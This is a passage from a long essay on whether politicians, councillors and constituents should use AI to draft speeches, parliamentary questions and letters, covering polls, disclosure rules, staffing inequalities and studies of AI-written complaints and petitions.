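Nobody seems to have tested the claim on politicians. A suitable experiment would recruit legislators or local councillors and have each prepare several short speeches on unfamiliar bills. They would write one speech themselves, edit an AI draft for another, and have an aide draft another. Some could be allowed only to ask for advice. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) used a similar rule with student writers, allowing one group to ask three questions of a chatbot that offered only general guidance.

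After each speech, an interviewer who didn't know how it had been written would ask every speaker the same hostile questions, and judges would score the answers. The researchers should also record each speaker's position before the drafting, after the speech and a few weeks later, to see whether the writing had changed their position.

The experiment could be quite small, because each person would serve as his own comparison. To compare two ways of drafting, the number of people needed is roughly

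n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − r) / d²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between one person's scores under the two methods. The other numbers are the usual allowances for chance. If *r* is 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 32 people. Detecting a difference of 0.2, about the size of the opinion shift in the 2023 experiment, would take 196, which probably means recruiting councillors.

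The study needs to control most carefully for preparation time. Writing a speech takes longer than editing one, so people who wrote their own might answer questions better only because they had spent more time on the bill. Some participants should therefore get an AI draft and spend the time saved answering an aide's questions about it. If they did as well as the people who wrote their own speeches, politicians could safely stop writing theirs, provided they spent as much time preparing.

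## What voters and parliaments ask politicians to disclose

Voters can't see how a politician prepared a speech, so they learn that an aide or a chatbot helped only if somebody tells them. In November 2026, *The Mail on Sunday* published a photograph of Andy Burnham's aide asking ChatGPT how to make the prime minister's conference speech "a little more emotive", according to *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, Press Association, 2026).

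Downing Street replied that Burnham writes most of his own speeches, conceding that other people write the rest. It offered this as a defence, so it seems to have expected voters to object less to staff writing some of his speeches than to him consulting a chatbot and rejecting its advice.

### What people tell pollsters

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people online in the UK and Japan in November 2024 for *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025). They asked respondents how far they would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years, from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely"). The table gives the average scores.

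| Use of AI | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Almost half of the British respondents gave AI support for MPs the lowest possible score, and nearly four in five gave that score to AI taking the decisions. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) cites the survey as showing that almost half did not support MPs using AI "in any capacity". That overstates the finding, because the question was about decisions and did not mention speeches, research or letters. Someone could dislike AI guiding an MP's vote but not mind it summarising reports.

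The British figure also leaves out many people without a view. YouGov questioned 1,322 people, but the researchers dropped 332 who answered "Don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis. If none of those 332 were firmly opposed, the share of firm opponents would fall from almost half to a little over a third. But the figure counts only people who gave the lowest of the five scores, so it leaves out those with milder objections.

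British respondents' general attitudes to AI affected their answers more than their party politics did. With other factors held constant, support for AI helping MPs was about 0.4 points higher on the far right than on the far left. It was about 1.4 points higher among people who rated AI most beneficial than among those who rated it least beneficial. So some of the opposition is probably to AI itself, rather than to politicians getting help.

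Polling for *The Economist* in September 2026 suggests that people do also hold politicians to a special standard. Wilson (2026) reports in *Should MPs be using AI in the House of Commons?* that British voters "strenuously disapprove" of politicians using AI to write but are happy for marketers, assistants or even teachers to do so. Wilson gives no percentages or question wording, so it is hard to say how widespread the disapproval is. But this poll was about writing, so it is more relevant to speeches than the 2024 survey. A voter who accepts a teacher's AI-written worksheet but not an MP's AI-written speech presumably expects the speech to show something about the MP.

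The chatbot that the MP Mark Sewards released in August 2025 prompted YouGov (2025) to ask 7,351 British adults on 6 August whether they would rather contact their MP through a chatbot that gave instant responses or through existing methods. Going by the order of the answers, about 10% preferred the chatbot and 52% preferred existing methods. PoliticsHome reports that Sewards had to add safeguards after journalists got his chatbot to produce some unusual responses. Nobody reads a chatbot's replies before they go out, so the poll doesn't show what voters think of letters that AI drafts and an aide checks.

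None of these polls asked the same people about speeches, research and letters separately, though MPs often make that distinction. Ben Carr, a Canadian Liberal, told The Canadian Press that writing an entire speech with AI is "somewhat problematic" but that he sees no harm in using it to organise ideas. Davey, who spent 18 months working in a British MP's office, argues that if voters don't want MPs to draft speeches with AI, they should let MPs use it for other work, such as answering mass email campaigns.

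Davey's bargain is reasonable for those campaigns, in which hundreds of constituents send the same text and the office already sends a standard answer. It is much less reasonable for personal letters, so a better poll would ask about the two separately. It should also ask about an aide doing the same jobs, to distinguish objections to AI from objections to delegation.

### What admitting it costs

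Voters may say they want politicians to be honest about using AI and still think less of those who are. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on the general effect. Participants consistently trusted people and organisations that disclosed using AI for their work less than those that disclosed nothing. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however it was worded. But participants reacted even worse when a third party exposed the AI use.

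Those experiments covered professors, managers, analysts and investment funds, among others, but not politicians. Party loyalty may protect politicians from some of the penalty. Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke found in a 2024 study that American voters strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI in campaigns, yet a party that used AI this way lost little favour. If voters forgive deception by their own side, they probably forgive an AI-drafted speech too. But a politician who has to win over undecided voters, or beat a rival from the same party, can't count on party loyalty.

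Disclosure may also harm the speaker's reputation without weakening his argument. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten points on a 100-point scale, and the labels did not significantly change that effect. So a minister who only wants to persuade people about a bill may lose little by disclosing, while a new candidate who wants to be admired for her mind has more to lose.

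Voters may welcome transparency in other forms. Pickering and colleagues cite a 2023 British experiment by Horvath and others in which people were more willing to accept AI in public services if the system was accurate, transparent and open to appeal. Participants were judging a service with published safeguards, not a person who had just admitted to taking help. A parliament that explained how its members use AI might also get a better reaction, though nobody seems to have tested this.

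The difference between confessing and getting caught creates a bad incentive. Suppose that admitting to AI drafting costs a member *d* points of trust and that exposure after keeping quiet costs *e* points. If *p* is the chance of exposure, silence costs *pe* on average, so it is the cheaper choice whenever

p < d / e

If a member would lose 10 points for admitting AI use and 15 for being exposed (both figures are invented), staying silent loses fewer points on average unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. The real chance is surely far lower. A detector's flag on one speech is not proof, and the member can deny using AI. Most exposures have come from accidents, such as a photograph taken on a train or a chatbot's note that somebody forgot to delete.

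Members seem to act on this incentive. Edinburgh Napier University says the lack of any disclosure in the British and Swedish texts surprised Suvanto and colleagues more than the AI use itself.

Silence about AI use also hurts members who write their own speeches, because voters can't tell them apart from silent members who use AI. Suppose that half of a 100-member chamber uses AI for speeches and one in ten of those users admits it. Five members admit it, and 45 of the 95 who say nothing also use it. A voter who knew these figures would put the chance that a silent member uses AI at 45/95, or 47%, barely less than the 50% for the chamber as a whole. A member who writes every word can say so, but a member who doesn't could make the same claim.

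### The rules in late 2026

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of national parliaments, published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in December 2024. The guidelines recommend labelling documents that AI helped produce, but they aren't binding and are mainly for the officials who run parliaments.

Neither the UK Parliament nor the US Congress appears to require members to disclose when AI has drafted a speech. The House of Representatives adopted an AI policy in September 2024, but it mainly covers how House offices use AI tools. More than 20 US states regulate deceptive AI images, audio or video in election campaigns, often by requiring a label. Those laws are meant to stop fabricated footage of a candidate and don't cover who drafted the candidate's own words.

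Canadian parties take different approaches. Wilson reports that Sandra Cobena, a Conservative MP, said her party had no specific rules on AI-written speeches but expected everyone to use AI "responsibly". The New Democratic Party, already embarrassed by Rob Ashton's AI-written answers on Reddit, was developing a policy for MPs' offices with their staff's union. A spokesperson said that neither the prime minister nor his staff use AI to generate statements or responses for the House, though voters have no way to check this.

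Legislators can be stricter than their voters, as in Japan. Japanese respondents in the 2024 survey were less hostile to AI in politics than British ones. Yet members of parliament couldn't use tablets in the chamber until recently, and Pickering and colleagues report that senior legislators and the media strongly criticized proposals to use generative AI in parliamentary responses.

The European Union has the only binding rule described here that covers AI-written text in general. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI in their work to disclose when it has generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million. In Chalmers University of Technology's release on the parliamentary texts, Suvanto calls the law "rather vague" and says that it exempts AI used only for editing,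 but that politicians may still reconsider what they report.

The exemption that matters most to politicians is wider than Suvanto describes. Nobody has to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A member of the Swedish parliament who asks a chatbot for a whole motion, reads it through and signs it would very likely be exempt. It is also unclear whether a motion counts as informing the public, since its main purpose is to get parliament to act. A speech read aloud is not published text, although the version on the politician's website might be.

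In practice, the duty applies mainly to offices that publish AI text without checking it, and few of them will add a label that reveals this. The exemption is still useful because it gives offices a legal reason to have someone review each draft and take responsibility for it. That nearly meets the demand that politicians be able to defend their words, but the reviewer can be an aide, and the politician may never see the text.

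The exemption's effect will depend largely on what counts as human review. When an AI tool invented a quotation for Ebba Busch's 2025 speech, her team checked it by asking the same tool. If a regulator accepts that as human review, the exemption will also protect careless offices.

### A statement from every office

In March 2026 Hannah Blythyn, then a Labour member of the Senedd, warned the chamber that undeclared AI use could further damage public trust and called for clear declarations. In September Allen proposed that each member publish a statement of how their office uses AI. An office could say that it doesn't use AI, uses it for research but not for speechwriting, uses it as an editor, or uses it for everything. Members would publish the statements beside the Register of Interests, where they declare outside jobs and property, and update them every few months. The Senedd had not adopted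 such a system when Allen wrote.

Several governments and parliaments already publish who works for politicians. The US House of Representatives publishes its members' office spending every quarter, including the names, job titles and pay of their staff. The British government publishes an annual list of special advisers. Voters can learn from such records that a politician employs a speechwriter, but not which speeches the speechwriter wrote. Allen's statement would give them roughly the same information about AI. Requiring an AI label on every speech would be a stricter rule for AI than for people, since legislatures almost never require members to credit a speechwriter.

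Requiring every member to file a statement would also weaken the incentive to keep quiet. A member who uses AI could no longer just stay silent. He would have to admit it or write something false on an official record. Suppose he would lose 60 points of trust if a false statement were exposed, compared with 15 for silence in the earlier example. Admitting AI use still loses him 10, so lying loses less trust on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in six. Many members may still face odds that low, but fewer than before.

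Schilke and Reimann's finding that compulsory disclosure also reduces trust is less worrying when every member has to disclose. A voter who thinks less of members who admit using AI will think less of most of the chamber, and will still have to choose among them. Politicians then lose trust as a group, which a parliament may well accept. But members would still be at a disadvantage against outsiders who disclose nothing, such as new candidates, so the duty would be fairer if it covered candidates too.

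Allen's categories need to be more precise, though, because "used as an editor" could mean fixing commas or rewriting every paragraph. Speeches, research, campaign emails and personal letters should have separate entries, since people may reasonably hold different views about each. An office should also say whether AI supplies arguments or only wording, and who checks the drafts. For example, if Burnham's office had already declared that staff sometimes ask a chatbot for comments on finished speeches, the photograph would have shown his aide following a declared practice. A label on each speech wouldn't have helped, since the speech reportedly contained nothing that ChatGPT had suggested.

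### Objections to disclosure

Many politicians think the public applies a double standard. Davey argues that people use AI themselves but expect politicians not to, and points out that news sites ran stories about MPs' AI use above their own AI-generated summaries. The complaint is fair about the general mood, but readers could see that the summaries came from an AI tool, which they couldn't with the parliamentary texts.

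The stronger complaint is that a minister who doesn't have to credit a speechwriter shouldn't have to credit a chatbot. If the concern is deception, that is mostly right. The exception is politicians such as local councillors, whom hardly anyone expected to have help, so their undisclosed use of AI could mislead voters. That reason for treating AI differently will weaken as people come to expect politicians in every office to use it.

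A more lasting reason is that AI developers have their own interests, as Devon Energy did when it drafted Scott Pruitt's letter. They gain or lose by how governments tax, regulate and buy AI, and a speech on those subjects could favour them without the politician noticing. Voters could judge this better if the statement named the AI products an office uses. This list belongs beside a register of outside interests, and politicians should have to declare drafts from lobbyists there too.

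A rule that relied on AI detectors would sometimes accuse innocent people. That is a good reason not to punish anyone on a detector's evidence, but it doesn't count against asking members to declare what they do. Registers of interests also depend on members telling the truth, and they are still useful because a false entry has consequences when evidence turns up.

If an office says it never uses AI but several of its speeches are flagged as AI-written, that could justify asking to see its drafts. If the member can produce notes or earlier versions, that should settle the matter. Providing them would add little work for offices that already keep drafts, as speechwriters do.

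Labelling AI text may seem pointless once nearly every text has had some help from AI. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion article attacking the US treasury secretary, and that he compared this to using a calculator for maths problems. Paul Gigot, who edits the opinion pages of *The Wall Street Journal*, defended him and called AI "a fact of modern life". Druckenmiller's article circulated widely both before and after people learned that he had used AI.

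Druckenmiller had less to lose from the disclosure than most politicians, because readers already knew from his record as an investor that he understood bond markets. But a little-known candidate's article may be the best evidence voters have of how she thinks. The calculator comparison also understates AI's role, because a chatbot given a vague request will choose some of the arguments, while a calculator only does the sum it is given.

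The objection holds for simple labels, however. When one speech in ten uses AI, a reliable label raises a voter's estimate that a particular speech did so from 10% to 100%. When 19 in 20 use it, the same label raises the estimate only from 95% to 100%. A claim to have used no AI would then be far more informative to voters, but it is also the claim that members would have most reason to fake. Disclosing whether AI checked the spelling or supplied the arguments would stay informative for longer, because offices will still differ in how much they delegate when they all use AI.

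## Whether AI drafting helps politicians who have no speechwriters

The politicians who would have to declare their use of AI under Allen's proposal have very different amounts of human help. Political capacity, meaning the time, skill, staff and money a person has to make a case in public life, is greatest at the top of government. Recent American presidents have employed several full-time speechwriters, and British ministers can call on civil servants and special advisers. A member of the US House of Representatives may hire up to 18 permanent staff. A British MP has a staffing budget of more than £250,000 a year, which must also pay for staff who handle constituents' problems. The 400 members of New Hampshire's House of Representatives earn $100 a year and have no personal staff. Most British councillors also have no personal staff.

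MPs with the same budget also use it differently. In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Ben Obese-Jecty says he has a chief of staff, an assistant, a caseworker, a researcher and an intern but writes all his own questions to ministers. Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat, says his chief of staff drafts most of his questions and also writes speeches. MPs from large parties can also ask party researchers for help, while independents have only their own office.

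### Nearly free drafts

Anyone can get a first draft from a chatbot at little or no cost. That should matter most to independents, small parties whose one or two members have to speak on everything, and newcomers who don't yet know what a motion or an amendment looks like. Everyone with a UK parliamentary account has Microsoft's Copilot Chat, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025), so an independent MP has the same basic tool as a party leader, though nobody records how they use it.

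Some of the Northern Irish councillors who suddenly began to write well may have had good arguments for years that they couldn't put on paper. A politician working in a second language may be in the same position. She can write in her first language and ask an AI to translate, but she then has to check the translation in the language she knows less well.

Free AI drafting can narrow the gap between politicians with and without speechwriters when the better-staffed office can write more speeches than its politician can deliver. As a rough illustration, suppose a speech takes eight hours to write and two to check. A councillor with five spare hours a week can produce one a fortnight, and an office with 100 staff hours a week can produce ten a week. If a chatbot cuts the writing to half an hour, the councillor can produce two a week and the office 40. The office still produces 20 times as many,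 but no politician can deliver 40 speeches a week, so most of its gain goes unused, while the councillor can deliver both of hers.

Drafting help therefore narrows the differences between politicians most where something limits how much they can usefully say. However, if the office keeps to ten speeches a week, it can spend the 75 hours left over on improving them.

### Baroness Campbell's voice

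On 13 October 2026 Jane Campbell, a disabled member of the House of Lords, gave a speech in a computer-generated copy of her own voice. She has used a ventilator full-time since 2012. Disability News Service's *Disabled peer uses AI tech to recreate the voice* (2026) reports that she made the copy from older recordings, including a radio interview, with ElevenLabs software. She was the first member of either House to deliver a speech with an AI voice generator. PoliticsHome's *AI has given me back my voice* (2026), published ten days later and presumably written by her, calls the technology potentially transformative for parliamentary democracy.

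Campbell used speech synthesis, which turns a finished text into sound. A language model that drafts a speech chooses the words, so it raises different questions. In Goffman's terms, the machine was only the animator, and Campbell remained the author and principal. In ghostwriting, the politician is usually the animator and somebody else is the author. Bormann's charge of deception does not apply here, because the voice did not mislead listeners about her mind or abilities.

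Before this, a personal assistant read out parts of Campbell's speeches, and she found it exhausting to read the rest. Some colleagues couldn't follow much of what she said. The Lords procedure committee allowed the recordings as a reasonable adjustment under equality law. Campbell accepts that she can't use a recording to answer the previous speaker, because she must prepare the speech in advance.

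A disabled member who finds typing slow or painful could also use AI to compose, giving a chatbot six short notes and asking for a speech. That could be a great help, but the member would need to check the reasons the chatbot added, as any other politician would.

### An ordinance in Porto Alegre

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, had ChatGPT write an ordinance on replacing water meters, which the council passed unanimously. *AI-Generated Law*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes it as the first enacted law known to have come from AI. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the ordinance had become law. He told the Associated Press that the council would never have voted on it if he had said so earlier.

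The essay approves of the drafting but says Rosário should have told the council about it before the vote. His colleagues needed to know less than listeners to a speech would, because they were voting on the text itself and could read every clause. But they might have checked it more carefully if they had known, and he kept quiet because he expected them to object.

The unanimous vote shows that, even in 2023, a chatbot could write a local law that a council would accept. It is weak evidence that the law was good, because few councillors had a reason to oppose a measure about water meters, and some may not have read it closely. It is also weak evidence that AI drafting helps politicians without staff, because councillors in large Brazilian cities generally have paid aides.

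The essay's more useful point for legislators without staff is that lawmakers are turning to AI for drafts they used to get from aides, interns or lobbyists. A legislator with no aides or interns may have had only lobbyists to ask. A chatbot's draft may be slanted, but at least the company that wants the bill passed didn't write it.

### What staff add to the same tool

Well-staffed offices have chatbots too, and can get more out of them. In PoliticsHome's *We work for the AI minister*, Luna Mustfa, an adviser to Britain's AI minister, says she outlines three or four points, asks AI for a script and then criticises it. She says the argument she wants comes out of that editing. The office also uses AI to turn hundreds of written comments from local people into figures, which staff compare with their own reading.

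A councillor working alone could copy the first method if she had a free evening, but she would have to collect the comments before she could copy the second. A large party can also test five versions of a message on a panel of voters. AI makes it easy to write five versions, but somebody still has to recruit and pay the panel.

Checking is probably the biggest advantage of having staff. British government staff may use AI to help draft answers to parliamentary questions, but policy officials review every answer, according to a ministerial reply in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). People who know the subject therefore check a minister's AI draft, while a councillor without staff has to find the mistakes herself. Staff don't guarantee accuracy, as Ebba Busch's invented quotation showed, but at least one of them can be assigned to check the sources.

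The same difference exists between countries. In *Legislative Studies in the Time of AI-Powered Parliaments*, Bromo and Gambacciani cite the Inter-Parliamentary Union's view that wealthier parliaments are far better placed to adopt AI, and report that two-thirds of legislatures in developing countries lack the digital systems to experiment with it. They are discussing official tools for tasks such as sorting amendments, and members anywhere can use a public chatbot. But a chatbot is more useful to a member whose parliament publishes searchable debates and laws, because she can check its claims against them.

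If this argument is right, politicians without staff will soon write about as well as those with staff, but will still know less about whether their claims are true and which arguments are worth making. Voters would find that gap harder to see than a badly written speech.

### Twice as many written questions

MPs and peers can put written questions to ministers, who must reply in writing. The main government departments received 90,331 in 2025, up from 49,125 the year before, according to Sky News' *Number of written questions to government departments doubles in a year*. The 2024 general election, which left less time for questions that year, explains only part of the rise. In the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 10 June, a senior clerk said that 500 or 600 a day had become normal, and a colleague recalled that 200 or 300 had seemed a lot ten years earlier.

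The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) says that Commons clerks blamed AI for the increase in MPs' questions. In the Sky report, which has the same departmental figures, the accusation comes from unnamed government sources, whose departments have to answer the questions. One said that some MPs' questions were so random that they would look no different if AI had written them all. The two clerks didn't blame AI when they described the increase to the Procedure Committee the day after the Spectator article. They described AI as a tool their own office had begun using to find duplicate questions.

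Sky found no MP who admitted using AI to write questions, and four MPs denied it when the committee asked them. These MPs have as much reason to deny it as the government has to allege it. Obese-Jecty, whose number of questions for July to December rose from 150 in 2024 to 1,683 in 2025, keeps a list on his phone. He told the committee he could write a question faster than he could teach a language model the wording clerks want. Morello asked whether anybody had found evidence of AI use.

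The pattern of the increase suggests that AI was at most one cause. Ten MPs, about 1.5% of the House, tabled 20% of the Commons questions in late 2025. The number from the Lords barely changed, although peers have the same Copilot accounts. The comparison is imperfect because peers face tighter limits on how many questions they can table. Still, if easier drafting alone were responsible, more members would probably have tabled more questions.

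The Hansard Society lists AI as one factor behind the number of written questions, along with an easier online system, poor answers that lead to repeat questions, and a few very heavy users. New MPs also have a strong reason to write, because they struggle to get called in the chamber. Obese-Jecty estimated that about 95% of his applications to ask oral questions failed. Written questions were already helping newcomers to be heard, whether or not they used a chatbot.

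### Whether more questions meant more scrutiny

The extra questions cost money. The Procedure Committee (2026) reports that the government answered 80,810 questions in 2025 at an average cost of £219 each, or £17.7 million in all. The committee also heard that people judge how active MPs are by how many questions they ask, which rewards asking more questions whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

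Clerks have less time to improve each question. They used to query about 25% of questions, but the share fell to 15% in the 2024–26 session and is now 6%, though the rules haven't changed. One MP submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which duplicated their own earlier ones. The clerks' AI tool lists earlier questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one, but staff decide what to do about them, according to UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

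Ministers say the growing number of written questions makes their answers worse. Alan Campbell, the leader of the House of Commons, said in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) that the increase "inevitably has an impact on the quality of the answers". MPs say they ask more questions because the answers are bad. When Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, asked which clinical criteria the government was considering for a specialised service for people with severe ME, a chronic illness, the reply listed general factors, such as cost and the number of patients, but no clinical criteria. Morello said he sometimes gets a proper answer only on the third or fourth attempt. Both sides are probably right, since a vague answer leads to another question, which leaves officials less time for the next answer.

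Doubling the number of questions increases what MPs learn only if the share of useful answers falls by less than half. Suppose the number of questions rises from 100 to 200 while the share of useful answers falls from 50% to 30%. Parliament gets 60 useful answers instead of 50, but at £219 a question, each extra useful answer costs £2,190. An MP who still asks ten questions gets three useful answers instead of five. The Procedure Committee found that a few heavy users were harming MPs who ask sparingly. If AI makes it easier for everyone to ask, newcomers could lose much of what they gain from it.

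A limit on parliamentary questions can protect politicians who have no speechwriters. MPs can submit 20 a day online when the House is sitting but had no limit in longer recesses, and seven MPs submitted more than half of the nearly 6,500 questions in the summer of 2026. *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026) reports that the government has accepted a cap that would have allowed each MP 70 that summer. Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny". The cap would give an independent with a chatbot the same maximum as an MP with four aides, so choosing the right questions would matter more. But it works only while most MPs stay well below it. If 100 MPs used AI to submit their full allowance, they would submit 7,000 questions, more than the whole House did that summer.

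### The comparison that would settle it

The measurements of AI use cited here mostly compare chambers and years, so we can't tell from them whether politicians with little help use AI more. *The Economist* found a higher rate of AI text in the Lords than in the Commons. Peers have no staffing budget, so they may be using AI in place of staff, but the two Houses differ in many other ways.

A better study would follow individual legislators from before ChatGPT's release, recording their party, years of service and number of staff. It would count their speeches and amendments, run an AI-text detector on them, and have researchers check a sample of the factual claims. American state legislatures would suit this study better than the House of Commons because staffing varies much more among their members.

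The study should measure the gap in prose quality separately from the gap in accuracy. Suppose readers used to score the prose of well-staffed members at 70 out of 100 and that of unstaffed members at 50, and now score them at 75 and 70. The gap in prose has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If the share of correct claims meanwhile rose from 90% to 95% in the well-staffed group but stayed at 80% in the other, the gap in accuracy grew from 10 points to 15. AI would then have brought unstaffed politicians closer to their well-staffed colleagues in prose but not in accuracy.

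An experiment could also test whether having a researcher check claims reduces the mistakes councillors make with chatbots. A council association could give some councillors a chatbot, others a chatbot and a shared researcher, and the rest neither. British MPs already share researchers in the House of Commons Library, which Munt called "absolutely fantastic". If the councillors with a researcher made far fewer mistakes than those with only a chatbot, a council that wanted to help members without staff should pay for the researcher first.

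## Whether AI drafting helps citizens who write to officials

Constituents have even less drafting help than unstaffed councillors. A woman who wanted her MP to do something about her damp flat used to have to write the letter herself, ask a friend for help or visit an advice centre. Now she can describe the problem to a chatbot and get a clear letter in a minute.

Few people seem to think it is wrong for citizens to write to officials with AI, and many who object when politicians use it seem to agree. Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship*, count it as a possible benefit. They point out that deliberative democracy, in which citizens justify political decisions to one another, assumes that everyone can argue equally well. Language models could reduce "argumentative inequality" by helping people who write or reason less fluently, though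 perhaps only those with good access to the technology.

### What a letter leads an MP to believe

Bormann objected that a ghostwritten speech misleads voters about a candidate's mind, which they need to judge before giving him power. An MP doesn't choose his constituents, and he should help a woman with a damp flat however well she writes, so an AI-drafted letter does little harm if it makes her seem more eloquent than she is.

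Constituents have also long signed words that other people wrote. Campaign groups write emails that a supporter can send with one click. In Goffman's terms, the group is the author and the supporter is the principal, because she adopts the email's position as her own. MPs' staff complain about the number of these emails but seldom accuse the senders of dishonesty.

Still, an MP who receives a letter assumes that a real person in his constituency sent it, that she has the problem or holds the view it describes, and that she cared enough to sit down and write. If a constituent used a chatbot, only the last assumption may be wrong. An MP who thinks two careful pages took her an evening will overestimate how much the subject matters to her. That is a mild deception at most, and it will fade as MPs come to expect constituents to use AI.

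Constituents also owe less justification than ministers, who must give people reasons because they may impose policies on them. An MP can ignore a constituent's weak argument. Rawls thought that ordinary citizens owe one another reasons on basic questions of justice, so someone who writes about abortion should probably believe the arguments she sends, but she doesn't have to defend them through an hour of hostile questions.

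A constituent who drafts a letter with AI is still responsible for its facts. If the letter says that the council ignored three reports of damp, a caseworker will ask for the dates. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarising a *Guardian* investigation in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), reports that Britain's information regulator says AI-written requests can contain invented information, and that some letters to public bodies cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain. Staff still have to work out whether these letters describe a real problem, so a constituent who sends one without reading it delays her own case and other people's.

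### Emails from people who did not exist

It is much worse to send letters from constituents who don't exist. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer such letters if an AI had written them. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the researchers started with letters by students, then gave GPT-3, an advanced model at the time, requests such as "write a right-wing letter on gun control". A program alternately sent human-written and AI-written emails to about 7,200 legislators, 32,398 emails in all.

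The six topics were guns, health, policing, reproductive rights, schools and taxes. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that the researchers phoned about 30 offices in seven states to ask how much email they received, then sent one message every other day to avoid looking like spam.

On three topics, legislators answered AI and human emails at rates too close to tell apart. On the other three, they answered the AI emails less often, by about two percentage points on average. A chart in Kreps (2023), *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, shows overall reply rates between 10% and 20%, so a two-point drop is a loss of roughly a tenth to a fifth of the replies.

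The experiment shows that legislators' offices were not screening out AI letters, at a time when few would have thought to try. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the email or read it closely, since many offices send standard answers. Some legislators later told the researchers that they could recognise the AI emails because they knew how their constituents wrote, but the similar reply rates suggest that most could not, or that they replied anyway.

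Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, but staff are also more suspicious, so the result could go either way. That suspicion may also lead staff to ignore real people whose letters sound like AI. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study whether knowing that AI may have written letters to officials changes how people think about taking part in politics.

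These emails had an author but no principal, because no constituent was committed to what they said. They would have been just as deceptive if students had written all 32,398. AI makes this kind of deception easier to carry out and harder to detect. In 2017 bots sent the US Federal Communications Commission more than eight million comments against its net neutrality rules. Those comments were detectable because they repeated the same wording, but a language model could word each one differently.

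An office can protect itself better by checking who sent a letter than by studying its prose. It can ask for an address, but Gothamist reports a warning that a campaign with a voter database could make its letters look local. For anything important, a phone call is more reliable.

### Who writes with AI, and what it gets them

The best evidence on who uses AI to write to powerful institutions comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 687,241 of them. It estimated that by August 2024 a language model had written or heavily altered 17.7% of the text. The method wrongly flagged 1.5% of text written before ChatGPT's release.

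AI accounted for slightly more of the text in areas with fewer graduates than is typical for their state (19.9%) than elsewhere (17.4%), the reverse of the pattern for most new technologies. Differences by location were larger. The share was 18.2% in highly urban areas and 10.9% in the rest, and it ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, with California and New York both close to 17%. Because these figures are for areas rather than individuals, the heaviest users in a less educated area could still be its graduates.

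Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, applied a stricter test to the same database, counting a complaint only if a detector gave it a score of at least 99%. By March 2024, 9.8% of complaints met that threshold. AI use rose first in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home, then evened out. It was also higher where more homes had internet access.

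Income probably affects which AI tools people use, since the most capable agents cost money (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan 2026, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*). More than a third of the British population had never tried ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026, when 63% had (Freedman 2026, *Drowning in slop*).

Using AI seems to help people who complain to banks. Shin and colleagues found that companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of complaints probably written by AI and 39.9% of those probably written by people. But people who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also estimated AI's effect using two traits of each sender's area that predict AI use: internet access and the share of residents who speak another language at home, both measured before ChatGPT. They estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by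 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of two points either way, assuming that these traits affect companies' decisions only through AI use.

That assumption can't be proved, but before ChatGPT the same two facts had no clear relationship with relief. Shin and colleagues also ran three experiments in which 1,010 people played complaint handlers. Participants were more likely to grant relief when AI editing had made a complaint clearer without changing its facts. The people who used AI on real complaints also seem to be those who would otherwise have done worse, so the researchers call AI an "equalizer".

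An AI drafting tool on the petition website Change.org did not help the people who used the site. In 2023 Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description, and it gave Australians the tool 11 weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to compare countries with and without the tool. The tool lengthened the typical petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters thought the writing was better and more persuasive. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and people who had written a petition before the tool arrived did worse with their next one.

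Corpus and colleagues suggest that the AI petitions may have lacked local detail, that readers may have suspected AI, or that people may have done less to share petitions they hadn't written themselves. The last two explanations would matter less for a complaint, because one handler has to decide on it. AI therefore probably helps constituents more when they ask an MP for help with a visa, which is more like a complaint, than when they ask for a vote against a bill, which is more like a petition.

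### A model of a thousand constituents

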